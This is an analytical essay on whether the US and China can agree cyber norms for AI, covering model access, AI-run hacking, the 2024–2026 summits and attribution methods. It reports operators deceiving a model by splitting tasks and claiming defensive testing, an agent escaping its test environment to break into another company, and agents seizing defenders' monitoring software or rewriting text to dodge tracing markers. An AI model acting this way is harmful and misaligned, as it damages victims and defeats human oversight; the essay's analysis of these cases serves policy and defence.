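# Can the US and China Agree on Cyber Norms for AI Systems? Attribution, Intent and Rogue Users

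## What a US–China agreement on AI hacking would cover

A US–China agreement on AI hacking would cover the use of artificial intelligence in cyber operations. A cyber operation means entering or disrupting a computer system without its owner's permission, whether to spy, steal, prepare an attack or do damage. No such agreement exists. The two leaders' September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both sides said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Neither has published a rule on what the other may hack with the help of AI.

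A working agreement would need commitments about conduct, some way to identify who carried out an attack, and a penalty for breaking the commitments. It would also need to define when a government is responsible for the actions of people on its territory, set up a channel for urgent warnings, and place some control on who uses the most capable models.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time go by the name of frontier models. Many of them are hosted: the model runs on its provider's servers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the provider can see what they ask and cut them off. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run, beyond the developer's sight. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

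For hacking, the main difference between open-weight and closed models is that only the developer of a closed model can cut off a user. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists what a developer permanently loses by releasing a model's weights: the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, because nobody is monitoring them while they probe it.

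*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all of China's models are open. The strongest American models are hosted, so a promise to cut off hackers would bind the two countries' companies unequally. An American provider could close a hacker's account. A Chinese developer could do the same for customers on its own servers, but it could not cut off someone running a downloaded copy.

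How much this matters depends on how good downloadable models are, and they are some months behind those kept on providers' servers. AISI put the gap in hacking skill at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 6 to 7 months in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that a Chinese model whose weights were released in November had matched Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three simulated networks. In July, the US government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved US users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Keeping a dangerous model on a provider's servers therefore seems to give defenders only months before a downloadable model catches up.

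Hosted models have their own weakness, because customers reach them with access keys, in effect long passwords, which thieves steal from careless companies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes a hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In such a case, the activity looks to the provider like the paying customer's own.

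### AI agents

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using software tools. Given a target, it can scan the network, try to exploit a weakness, read the result and choose what to do next.

The case that brought AI agents to governments' attention became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who used the company's coding tool to target about thirty organizations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such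 as making up passwords.

Controlled tests give a steadier measure. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 on one of AISI's simulated company networks. The network has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts; its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these scores are better evidence of how the models would perform against small, poorly guarded companies than against a defense ministry.

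Running an agent is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on that network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by early July. An attack that once needed a team and a budget now needs someone to choose the target and read the results, so an agreement between the two governments now has to cover people outside government too.

### Four kinds of cyber operation

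*Espionage* is the theft of secrets for a government's own use. It is the only one of the four kinds that states commonly treat as permitted. International law has no general ban on spying, and governments jail the spies they catch while running their own. After it came out in 2015 that hackers had taken the personnel files of about 21 million people from a US government office, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said the US would not have hesitated to do the same.

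*Commercial theft* means taking a company's designs or business plans to help a competitor at home. The United States has long called this unacceptable, and China accepted the distinction between commercial theft and espionage in a 2015 pledge. But the break-in can look exactly the same in both cases, because the difference lies in who receives the files. Anthropic's September 2026 account includes a Russian-speaking group that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, which would be as useful to a rival manufacturer as to an army.

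*Pre-positioning* is gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure to disrupt it in a later conflict. US agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had done this in American energy, water and transport networks, which Beijing denies. States have no settled view of the practice. The target country sees preparation for an attack, but the intruding country can argue that it has done no damage.

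*Disruption* is the damage itself, such as wiping data, stopping a factory or cutting the power. Governments generally condemn it in peacetime, especially against services the public depends on, but some have done it anyway. Stuxnet, a program that press investigations traced to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010.

An agreement "on AI hacking" could cover any or all of these. A ban on either disruption or espionage would require both governments to give something up, but they already call disruption wrong, whereas they regard espionage as ordinary statecraft.

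### Treaty, norm and confidence-building measure

A treaty legally binds its members. The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires them to make hacking a crime and to help each other's investigators. The United States has joined it, but China has not.

A cyber norm is a shared, usually voluntary rule on what states should or should not do in computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. A state that ignores this norm may face criticism or sanctions, but ignoring it does not itself break a treaty.

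Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice, are more modest still. They lower the risk that one side misreads the other, without banning any conduct. The incident channel from the September summit is one such measure, and either government could use it as agreed while continuing to hack the other.

American analysts disagree about how ambitious an agreement should be. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander want only a regular exchange between technical experts at this stage, not a treaty or shared norms. They would model any further step on the 2024 statement in which President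 Biden and President Xi each affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each side stated what it already intended to do, without making its restraint conditional on the other's.

A US–China statement without verification can only cover conduct that each government has already decided to avoid, regardless of what the other does. If one government gives something up *because* the other does, it needs to know whether the other has done so.

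### Who might be behind an attack

Most people picture *a state agency*, such as an intelligence service or a military unit, behind an attack. *A proxy* is a contractor, criminal group or other private party that a state tolerates or uses for its operations. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese group behind the 2025 campaign was "state-sponsored", a phrase that can cover either.

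A *rogue user* is a person or group that uses a frontier model for attacks without any government's approval. Kyle Chan, writing for the Brookings Institution, regards such misuse as one of the most pressing problems of advanced AI because the models are so cheap and widely available. In one case Anthropic described in 2026, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. The two governments' interests overlap most plainly on rogue users. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can do harm anywhere, and neither government can contain such misuse alone.

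*A third state* may attack either country, or do so in a way that throws suspicion on one of them. Finally, a *rogue agent* is an AI agent that enters systems nobody told it to enter. For example, a company might set an agent to practice on a test network, and the agent might find a way out to the internet and break into a stranger's server, an attack that no government or person wanted.

For decades, investigators shortened this list by assuming that sophisticated operations came from states and crude ones from amateurs, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts. Anthropic now considers that signal unreliable, after seeing a lone hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state spy all run the kind of campaign that until recently took many skilled people.

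Even a well-documented case can fit two categories. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese speakers probably living in the city of Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They scouted foreign government networks and gathered material in line with state intelligence priorities, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. But they kept their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China. These facts are consistent with either students building a portfolio or a proxy in training.

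### The same intrusion, doubted twice

Attribution means identifying, and sometimes publicly naming, the machine, person and government behind an attack. Intent means what a government wants from its cyber operations and which operations it is willing to give up. A hypothetical case shows how the two differ.

Suppose engineers at an electricity company in Ohio find an intruder in their network. Six weeks earlier, an AI agent had signed in with a maintenance contractor's password. It copied the network plans and the settings of forty substations, created a spare administrator account, and stopped. Its commands came through a rented server in Singapore. The agent ran on a hosted model, using an API key stolen from a dental-software firm in Lyon. The comments in its scripts are in Chinese.

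These facts don't establish who was responsible. It could have been a Chinese ministry, a freelancer hoping to sell the access, a gang planning extortion, or another country's intelligence service that told its AI agent to write in Chinese.

Now suppose that a defector gives Washington the order for the operation, signed by a Chinese intelligence officer, with a target but no purpose. Washington would know who ordered the operation, but the evidence inside the network would be the same. A spy would collect the plans and settings to learn how the American grid works, a saboteur would need them too, and either could use the spare account to get back in. If Beijing had promised to stop pre-positioning but not spying, Washington could not tell whether it had broken its promise. Washington also could not tell from the order whether Beijing would give up this kind of access if the United States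 did too. Chinese investigators would have the same two problems if the electricity company were in Sichuan and the notes were in English.

The United States and China have no agreed rule on AI hacking. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) described a shared interest in preventing AI tools from being used against either country, and doubt over whether each could trust the other to abide by a norm. A government may also refuse to make a promise because it intends to keep attacking. It is unclear whether the two countries would fail to agree for that reason or because neither could tell whether the other had kept its word.

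Whether better tracing would help depends on what keeps the governments from promising to give up their hacking operations. If they want to keep the operations, even perfect tracing would change little, because each would still refuse. If both would like such a promise but doubt the other would keep it, better evidence could make an agreement possible. These motives may also be hard to separate in practice, because a government that expects the other to cheat undetected has a reason to keep its own access.

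## What the two governments agreed between 2024 and 2026

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California six months earlier. US officials told reporters in advance that they wanted neither a joint statement nor technical cooperation, and the talks produced neither. In separate short accounts afterwards, the US government said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government explained what would count as misuse, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

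Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their published summaries of the meeting, but the leaders signed no document and set up no means of checking compliance. The summaries don't specify how much an AI system may do before a human decides, for example whether it may sort radar warnings or recommend a launch. They also don't mention hacking, although an intruder in the networks that carry launch orders could interfere with human control of nuclear weapons.

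### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on non-state actors, and China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

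A protocol would set out what each government does if, say, an extortion gang gets hold of a frontier model, while a dialogue only obliges them to meet. The two sides signed nothing on AI in Beijing, as Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

The two governments moved faster on trade than on AI. At the Beijing summit, they also chartered a Board of Trade, a standing body to manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive. The board began operating in September and held its first meeting, by video, on November 13. Even this uncontroversial body took six months to get from its charter to its first meeting, so the slow pace of the AI talks is only weak evidence that either government is stalling.

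### New York, September 20, 2026

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI".

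Bessent gave more detail in remarks to CNBC, which the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He wanted to start work on protocols so that both governments would share a view of the main risks. He named runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

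Bessent's list included hacking only as a topic for future talks, and only where no government is behind it. It did not cover state hacking between China and the US. The focus on non-state hacking fits the two governments' overlapping interests on rogue users, and it may also be the easiest part to discuss because neither side has to admit to anything.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September 24 meeting in New York the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must refer to that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came two years earlier. Bessent and He led the two sides, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, and the ministry said follow-up work would stay within the trade mechanism.

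In Geneva, the American delegation came from the State Department and the White House's National Security Council. In 2026, officials who negotiate tariffs handled the subject. Bessent's Treasury Department can impose sanctions on foreign hackers but doesn't direct American cyber operations, and He Lifeng works on the economy. The two men are well placed to set up a warning line, but a promise to stop pre-positioning would need the consent of military and intelligence agencies that neither runs.

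### Washington, September 23–25, 2026

Trump played down the prospects on the morning of his talks with Xi. According to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). But at the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

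The summit produced an agreement of sorts. Each government published its own list of results, and the passages on AI are nearly the same. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

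| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
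| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term itself | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. He considers it more accurate because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he has said all US documents will use it. The White House reported that Xi had agreed to the change, but the Chinese text, published the next day, uses "AI" throughout. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" the new term and "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it, CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

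The American text uses "SI incident" where the Chinese text uses "AI incident". For now this looks like only a courtesy to Trump, but it could cause trouble in the channel because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything. If an official read the American text that way, a break-in by an ordinary downloaded model would count as an incident only under the Chinese text.

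A bigger gap is that the fact sheet does not define an incident for either term, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

A Chinese source suggests that the negotiators ran out of time. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and the two countries would take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what was left to settle. The governments still had to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control. They also had to decide which events to report, how quickly and with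 what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report.

Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the talks to be part of a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. The two governments do disagree in substance on this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". A bilateral rule on hacking would not necessarily be global governance, but an administration that objects in principle to international control of AI will probably accept a warning line more readily than a limit on what its agencies may do.

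Foreign Minister Wang Yi went beyond the Chinese list in his briefing on the visit. He said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse could include hacking with AI, but Wang did not say whose misuse he meant, and the Americans had used the same word in Geneva for things China was doing. Each government could therefore endorse his statement while taking it to refer to the other's hackers, or only to criminals.

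One of the eight numbered items on the Chinese list covers drug enforcement, where the two countries' police had worked together on several cases and arrested dozens of suspects. The two governments can evidently cooperate against private criminals when they want to, and say so in public, but none of the eight items mentions hacking.

The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter for hacking, since a misread intrusion can start a crisis, but the Chinese statement does not mention cyber operations, and ABC News found it light on details.

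### Bessent's speech of November 10

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Washington expected the two sides to use their next meeting to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

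An exchange on testing could help with hacking indirectly. A developer that knows how well its model breaks into networks can use that knowledge to decide whether to release the weights, and two governments that measure this in the same way would at least have comparable results to discuss. But they would only be exchanging advice, which either could ignore. The channel also still lacked basic arrangements a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

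### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. Xi asked for joint work on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

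After the meeting, Trump told NBC in a television interview that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported this as an agreement, which seems overstated because the two leaders had not yet agreed on anything specific enough for either to break.

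Still, Trump's position had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and claimed Xi's support for that. Eight weeks later he accepted "guardrails", though only the smallest ones. The change makes it easier for American officials to negotiate details, but they can't infer from it which details he would approve.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made a more definite claim the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Because the agreement is known from his account, it is weaker than the nuclear statement of 2024, which each government published in its own name. Xi's reported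 call in Shenzhen for human control was too general to confirm the details.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is a much smaller set. Later in the same interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, which suggests he meant the smaller set.

Most cyber operations would fall outside either version of the rule. China's Ministry of State Security and America's CIA are civilian agencies, so they can spy without calling it military action. Unlike an air strike, copying files from a ministry is hardly a major operation, and secretly gaining access to a power grid may not look like one until somebody uses that access. The rule would apply most clearly to an attack that cut off a city's electricity in wartime.

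Even there, the rule would prohibit little. It requires a human to be "involved", and people have been involved in almost every AI-run attack seen so far. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 would have met Bessent's standard, because its human operators chose the targets and made the critical decisions. The rule might stop a military from releasing an agent to pick its own targets, which would be worthwhile, but a government could still hack as much as it likes under human direction.

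Bessent raised hacking himself in that interview, saying American companies' lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. So the American complaint about AI and hacking remained the day after the summit. His remedy was a faster American industry, and the only achievement he credited to the agreement with Xi was keeping humans in military decisions.

### The November round and the Miami summit

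It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November round. Both September texts promised an exchange in November, and Bessent had said it would be in Shenzhen. The leaders did discuss AI there. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "exchange" might simply mean their meeting, in which case the promise was kept. But a short conversation between two presidents could not have settled reporting deadlines or grades of risk, the work Yuyuan Tantian had expected in November.

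There is no public sign that officials held a separate session. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on November 24, five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. It suggested that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had announced, so the idea has some support in both capitals.

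Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Their agenda there is mostly trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says he expects easier subjects such as farm trade to advance before AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. A G20 rule on AI is even less likely than a bilateral one, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

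### The cyber conduct these texts forbid

None of the texts published between 2024 and 2026 forbids any kind of cyber operation. They do not mention espionage, commercial theft, pre-positioning or disruption, whether by people or AI agents. The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September texts set up a conversation and a channel, and Wang's promise to prevent misuse does not specify any act that either government would have to stop. Bessent's rule on military decisions, if China describes it the same way, would restrict how a government launches a major attack but not which targets it chooses.

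The intrusion into the Ohio electricity network would therefore not have broken any of these agreements, even if a Chinese ministry had sent the agent and Beijing had admitted it. It is also unclear whether China would have had to report the intrusion, because the two governments have not defined what counts as an incident. The limits on state hacking that both have endorsed are the pledge against commercial theft and the UN norm on critical infrastructure, which date from 2015 and were not written with AI in mind.

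## How an AI-run attack is traced to a machine and a person

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes three things an investigation can identify: the machine an attack came from, the human operator who launched it, and the party ultimately responsible, which may be a government. In Lin's hypothetical example, a man in Greece takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a hijacked home computer belonging to an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The man is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of that group had dinner with a close friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco but never mentioned hacking.

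Investigators would find the Arkansas computer first, because it contacted the victim directly. Finding the man in Greece would take much more work. Even if every fact were known, people could still disagree about whether Russia was responsible, because that is partly a question of law. Lin argues that what investigators should identify depends on what the victim wants to do. A company that only wants to shut out an intruder can stop once it has found the machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify the person. Under a US–China agreement, investigators would need to identify the responsible party, because only a government can violate the agreement.

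The "Q Model" in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. The tactical layer covers how the attackers got in, the operational layer covers the attack as a whole and the attacker's profile, and the strategic layer covers who is responsible and why. Investigators move back and forth between the layers, and their uncertainty usually grows as they go from technical questions to political ones. Forensic evidence can establish how an intruder got in, but it rarely reveals a motive.

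### From the victim's network to a server

Most investigations begin with technical traces that security firms call indicators of compromise, such as an address a machine contacted, a known malicious file or a telltale sequence of actions. In the hypothetical Ohio case, the engineers would have the contractor's sign-in, the spare administrator account and the address of the rented server in Singapore.

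Investigators would then try to find out who was using that server. Within the United States, Lin explains, they look up which internet provider an address belongs to and use a subpoena to get the customer's name. By then the provider may have deleted its logs, or many customers may share the address. Even if the provider can supply a name, that doesn't prove who was using the machine. If the machine is abroad, investigators can ask that country's police for help or hack into the machine themselves.

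Investigators can also link break-ins through shared servers, because attackers reuse servers to save money. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, their evidence included the officers' use of particular domain name servers.

AI agents need servers too, but AI makes those servers easier to replace. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used AI workflows to register web domains and set up hosting for its phishing emails. A group that uses a new server for each victim leaves fewer links between its operations. But AI users can still be careless. Anthropic also described a French-speaking extortionist who searched for stolen passwords on an industrial scale but exposed the address of their own staging server.

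### Habits, tools and targets

Analysts connect a server to a person or group largely through habits, and Rid and Buchanan give examples from before AI agents. Systems used by the Chinese officers indicted in 2014 checked for instructions during the Shanghai working day and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends. Reused code is another clue. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared parts that were not widely available. Language mistakes in a phishing email may hint at who wrote it. Targets can suggest a motive, since criminals tend to want credit card numbers and intelligence agencies want military plans.

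AI weakens some of these clues more than others. An agent can work without breaks, so if its human operators only approve major steps, the victim sees activity at all hours. Language mistakes disappear when a model writes the email, and the Chinese comments in the Ohio scripts would prove almost nothing if a model had written them.

Investigators used to be able to identify a group by its custom code for as long as it kept the same tools. The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware, and if so, they modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A group's targets are harder to disguise than its code. This group concentrated on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and Anthropic judged both its methods and its targets consistent with Russian state espionage. An impostor could pick the same victims, but would have to spend time on people whose secrets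 it might not need.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested how well an AI agent could imitate a known state hacking group. The researchers chose three Russian groups, one Chinese and one North Korean from ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques. They gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, one group's profile at a time. Before each attack, an AI defender spent 30 minutes securing the simulated network. The agent broke into a company network in all ten attempts but made almost no progress in ten attempts on a military network with stronger internal barriers.

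All 20 runs began with the same few techniques, such as scanning the network and guessing passwords, so a defender could not have told the five personas apart at that stage. Differences appeared only on the company network, where the agents got further. There, the share of the agents' techniques that matched the real group's official profile ranged from 55% for the North Korean persona to 80% for one of the Russian ones. In eight of the ten runs on that network, the agent also took over the defenders' monitoring software and sent commands through it, which was not in any of the profiles.

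Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a model can now easily stage a false-flag operation, one that looks like somebody else's work, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. Every agent had a persona, and intruders have many techniques in common, so it is unclear how many of the matches an agent without a persona would also have produced. The researchers did not ask analysts to guess which group they were looking at. The agents also did not use custom malware or encrypted control channels, or try to cover their tracks, all of which analysts would look for. A list of techniques is now poor evidence on its own, but a forger would probably need a more convincing imitation than this to fool an intelligence agency.

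A false flag is often meant to undermine public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, according to The Cipher Brief. A rough imitation of another attacker could do this without fooling investigators, because it gives an accused government an alternative story to point to.

An attacker's skill is also a much weaker clue than it used to be. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used 16 ATT&CK techniques. Five years earlier, that range might have suggested a mature, well-funded group.

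### Identifying the model from its code

If a model wrote the attacker's tools, investigators may be able to tell which one. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) compared programs by four models in four programming languages and found consistent differences between the models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) introduced a classifier that distinguishes models by the C programs they write. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier picked the right model out of five more than 95% of the time.

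These tests supply a short list of models to choose from. A real investigator doesn't know which models to put on the list, and the attacker may have used several or edited the code by hand. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying families of related models instead.

Correctly identifying the model would also reveal little about who the attacker was. Suppose the Ohio investigators established that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had written the scripts. Anyone in the world could have downloaded it, so the finding would be about as strong evidence of Beijing's involvement as the use of a Chinese-made laptop. Identifying a hosted model is more useful, because investigators then know which company to ask for records.

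AI can also help analysts. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether two pieces of code had the same author, with no special training for the task, and was right 87.2% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. But an error rate of about one in eight is low enough for sorting leads and too high for accusing a government. Analysts may also wrongly link two hackers who used the same model to write their code, because the common author they detect may be the model.

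### What the provider of a hosted model can see

When an attacker uses a hosted AI model, the model's provider is a new source of evidence, because it can log every request, including the time, the account and the full text of the input and output. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees the attack without knowing which account is behind it, while the provider knows the account but can't see what the agent does outside the provider's systems. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both companies noticed something wrong, but they identified the source only when they connected their separate investigations.

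Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to its records in a provider's logs. An authorized investigator plants a marker in something the agent will read, notes the time, and asks providers to search their logs for it. The simplest marker is a unique piece of text, such as a made-up reference number. In tests, the search found every marker of this kind when the operator did not filter what the agent read.

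A careful attacker can destroy an exact marker by having the text rewritten before it reaches the model. The researchers also tried combinations of ordinary features that survive rewording, such as the purpose and layout of a web page. They planted five at a time in the pages that a hacking agent had to read, and counted a session as a match if the provider's software detected at least four. This found 96.4% of the marked sessions. When the attacker knew the whole list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared, the figure fell to 71.4%. In separate runs, such rewriting also reduced the share of hacking exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

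False matches are a bigger problem. The software wrongly matched 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions, an estimate based on only 150 sessions. If 1,000 other customers were each running a session at the time and the same rate applied, about 36 innocent customers would be flagged along with the attacker. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a list of candidates for investigators to review. The list could not support an accusation by itself.

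The Ohio engineers found their intruder six weeks late, so they could no longer plant a marker. But the agent had read their network plans, and any long, distinctive passage from those plans could serve as one if the model's provider still had its logs. The engineers would need to guess which provider to ask, or ask all of them. If the model ran on a Chinese company's servers, American investigators would need cooperation from that company and probably from Beijing.

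### Hosted, open-weight and stolen models

The evidence that survives depends on how the attacker gained access to the model. An attacker may steal an access key, which leaves the model on its provider's servers, or the model's weights, which can then run anywhere.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who holds the prompts | Where the account leads | What identifying the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
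| Hosted, own account | The provider | To the customer, or to a false identity | Which company to ask |
| Hosted, stolen key | The provider | To the owner of the key, who is also a victim | Which company to ask |
| Open-weight, on a hosting service | The hosting service | To that service's customer | Little, since many services can run it |
| Open-weight, on the attacker's own machines | Only the attacker | Nowhere | Little, since anyone can download it |
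| Stolen weights, on the attacker's own machines | Only the attacker | Nowhere | Possibly a lot, if the developer never released the model |

In the Ohio case, the account would lead to the dental-software firm in Lyon. The provider would still have the prompts, which might reveal the operator's working language, other targets and the hours when a person stepped in. Prompts can reveal a lot about the people behind an attack. Anthropic's investigators traced the group to Changsha and also learned two students' field of study and found out about one student's job interviews.

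A thief who runs stolen model weights leaves no logs of that use with the developer. But if very few people could have a copy, recognizing the model in an attack would considerably narrow the list of suspects. The theft itself may also have left traces.

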